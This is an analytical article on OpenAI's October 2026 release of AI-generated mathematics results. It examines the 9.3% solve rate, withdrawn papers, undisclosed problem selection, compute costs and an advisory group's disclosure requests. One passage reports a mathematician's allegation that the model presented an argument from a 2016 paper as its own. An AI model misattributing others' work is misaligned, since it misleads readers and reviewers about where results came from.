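The Lean rates are likely to rise, because OpenAI has promised to add more formalizations as it obtains them. The count of 156 could double without the model solving any more problems. It could also fall if mathematicians find that some of the formal statements don't match the original problems.

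The rounded denominator adds some uncertainty to the 9.3% figure. The true rate is between 9.2% and 9.4% if OpenAI rounded to the nearest hundred, and between 8.3% and 10.6% if it rounded to the nearest thousand.

### One sign error and three withdrawn papers

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, as Retraction Watch reported.

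The withdrawals hardly affect the solve rate. If each of the three withdrawn papers was the only one in its group, the count falls to 369 and the rate to 9.2%. If their groups included other valid papers, the count may still be 372. Leech and colleagues found that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Even if all 17 were failures, each in a different group, the rate would be 355 of 4,000, or 8.9%.

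But these are only the errors that people found in the first four days. About 216 groups had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warns in its notes on the repository, which Fortnow quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The rate would fall to about 8.8% if a tenth of the 216 turned out to be wrong, and to 6.6% if half did.

Errors can also spread, because some of the papers build on others. For example, Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. A 62-page paper from OpenAI proves the same for solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being correct,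 the chance that all three were correct would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

The zeta function paper, which four other papers in the release cite, is better supported. It has a complete Lean proof, which someone else has replicated. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's library, so Leech and colleagues think a misformalization is unlikely.

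### How hard the 4,000 problems were

OpenAI's announcement mentions statistics about the number of attempted problems but gives no rule for choosing the problems. Leech and colleagues call them "major open problems", which doesn't specify how they were selected.

The missing selection rule could considerably change what the 9.3% means. OpenAI might have collected every open problem it found in certain sources. Or it might have started with 10,000 problems, asked a model which ones looked promising, and kept 4,000. In that case, the 372 results would only establish a solve rate of at least 3.7% on the original list.

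As one clue about difficulty, Leech and colleagues report apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the top open problems in mathematics. The model's solve rate on these was 18% if OpenAI tried all 500, and higher if it tried fewer. The other 282 results came from between 3,500 and 3,910 problems, depending on how many of the 500 OpenAI tried, for a rate of 7% to 8%.

So the model seems to have done at least twice as well on the most prominent problems as on the rest. This assumes that each of the 90 problems corresponds to one group. The gap might also have little to do with difficulty, since OpenAI may have spent more on famous problems or tried only those of the 500 that looked promising.

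A breakdown by difficulty would be more useful than the total. Suppose 1,000 of the problems were moderately hard and the other 3,000 were much harder. The model might have solved 300 of the first group (30%) and 72 of the second (2.4%), or it might have solved 93 and 279 (9.3% of each). Both cases add up to 372, so the total doesn't show whether the model did worse on the harder problems.

### How long the model tried

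The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. August's $200 per result falls within this range.

Because this is an average, a few results that took much longer than the rest could account for much of it. For example, if 371 results took two hours each and one took 374 hours, the average would be three hours. OpenAI notes in its repository that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result took far more than three hours.

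It isn't clear how many other results were exceptions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, but Dent's report uses "most" instead of "almost all". If 95% of the results were produced this way, the model solved about 353 problems without extra help, or 8.8% of the roughly 4,000. If only 60% were, it solved about 223, or 5.6%.

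The model may also have attempted a problem more than once, even if each result came from a single prompt. It might have failed twice and then solved the problem from a fresh prompt on the third try, and each attempt would still have used one agent and one prompt. If every problem had three independent attempts with the same chance of success, a final rate of 9.3% would correspond to 3.2% per attempt.

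The manuscripts also seem to come from more than one day's work. The zeta function paper has the date 30 September in its file name, and the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem has 6 October. These may just be the dates of the write-ups, but OpenAI could also have gone back to some problems with better prompts or a newer version of the model.

Even an average time for the roughly 3,600 failures would help, since failed attempts often run until they hit a limit. If each failure took ten hours, the failures would have used about 36,300 hours and the successes only 1,100, or about 100 hours of computing per published result. If OpenAI instead stopped every attempt after four hours, it might have solved many more problems by letting them run longer.

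### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI says it consulted the advisory group and drew on *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which the group had published a week before OpenAI's release. TechSpot describes the group as independent and reports that OpenAI helped assemble it.

| The advisory group's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Number of failures on problems of comparable difficulty | About 4,000 problems attempted, with no breakdown by difficulty in the announcement |
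| How the lab chose the problems | No selection rule in the announcement |
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and summarized reasoning for each result | Provided for ten results |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro usage, with an average of about three hours |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
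| A repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
| Funding to help people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |
| No more tests of advanced problems on closed models | Declined |

OpenAI therefore disclosed more in October than in August. But the group asked about failures on problems "of comparable difficulty", and the total of about 4,000 doesn't show how many failures were on such problems. If most were on much harder problems, the model's success rate on problems like the ones it solved could be far above 9.3%.

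The ten sets of prompts and reasoning summaries cover less than 3% of the results. Readers can use them to estimate how often prompts contained a useful hint only if OpenAI picked them at random. If none of ten random prompts contained a hint, the 95% upper bound on the share with hints would be about 26%. Hand-picked prompts may be unusual, so they can't support such an estimate.

Some of the missing information may have been hard to produce in a week. OpenAI had presumably chosen most of the problems before the advice came out, and it may not have kept records of their difficulty. It could still publish the list of problems, so that mathematicians could rate their difficulty without knowing which ones the model had solved.

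### Praise, complaints and OpenAI's replies

Many mathematicians were impressed by individual results. TechSpot reported that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that the zeta function result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari's comment and judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

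There is less agreement about how original the proofs are, which a solve count doesn't measure. Leech and colleagues quote another commenter who saw "nothing much" new in the zeta function paper. The paper introduces a new sieve, a method for filtering whole numbers by their prime factors, and presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. According to the Scientific American report that Slashdot quotes, mathematicians will need months to determine whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques.

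Some of the complaints are about credit. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that OpenAI had effectively plagiarized his research in the August result on sphere packing. The proof depends on an argument that the model presented as its own but that first appeared in a 2016 paper Miller co-wrote. He sees a systematic pattern that "points to research misconduct".

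If Miller is right, the improved estimate still counts as a new result, but less of the mathematics behind it came from the model. Missing citations also make it harder to check that a problem was open. Suppose reviewers found earlier solutions to 23 of the 234 or so fully solved problems. Removing these from both the numerator and the denominator would leave 211 of 3,977, or 5.3% instead of 5.9%. They would also have to search for published solutions to the failed problems, which they can't do without a list of those problems.

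OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in its August announcement. It also said that claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the result came about. In October, it published rules for revising the papers and their citations, and committed to better citations and clearer explanations in future releases.

On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they described as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations. They also asked for volunteers in each field to review the revisions. The solve count may fall if the reviewers find errors, or their work may increase the number of results that people trust.

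Other critics object to the whole enterprise. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. The advisory group asked AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use. It argued that human understanding remains the point of mathematics and that labs should not use their results as marketing.

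OpenAI answered that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. Access to the model would do more than further statements to help readers interpret the 9.3%. Mathematicians could rerun a sample of the solved problems, measure how often the model succeeds, and see how much the rate depends on the budget.

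Commenting on the August results, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, praised Astra but warned that success in mathematics doesn't prove a general ability to do science, according to eWeek. Mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, which fields such as cancer research lack. His warning also applies to the October release, since all 372 results are in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

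### Problems solved in the following two months

Several of the most famous problems still open on 6 October were solved soon after. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026. In October, Calegari and others were still discussing the much weaker zeta function result as a surprise.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Tao reported the result that month. OpenAI's September solution had needed an outside force.

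Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture was that every four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model found spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean. This is the question in Epoch AI's collection for which mathematicians did not agree that a disproof was possible.

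OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the 4,000 problems, so these three may not have been among them. They still show how quickly conclusions about unsolved problems can become outdated, since a claim in early October that AI couldn't solve them would have been proved wrong within 60 days.

These three later solutions don't show that the October model could have solved the problems with more time. The later work may have involved newer models, much larger budgets or more human guidance, and Buckmaster and Alpöge are experts who worked closely with the AI. We also can't use these three cases to estimate what share of the roughly 3,600 failures is now solvable, since we heard about them only because somebody solved them.

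A random sample would give a better estimate. If OpenAI gave a newer model 100 of the failed problems, chosen at random, and it solved 20, it could probably solve between about 440 and 1,010 of all 3,628 failed problems.
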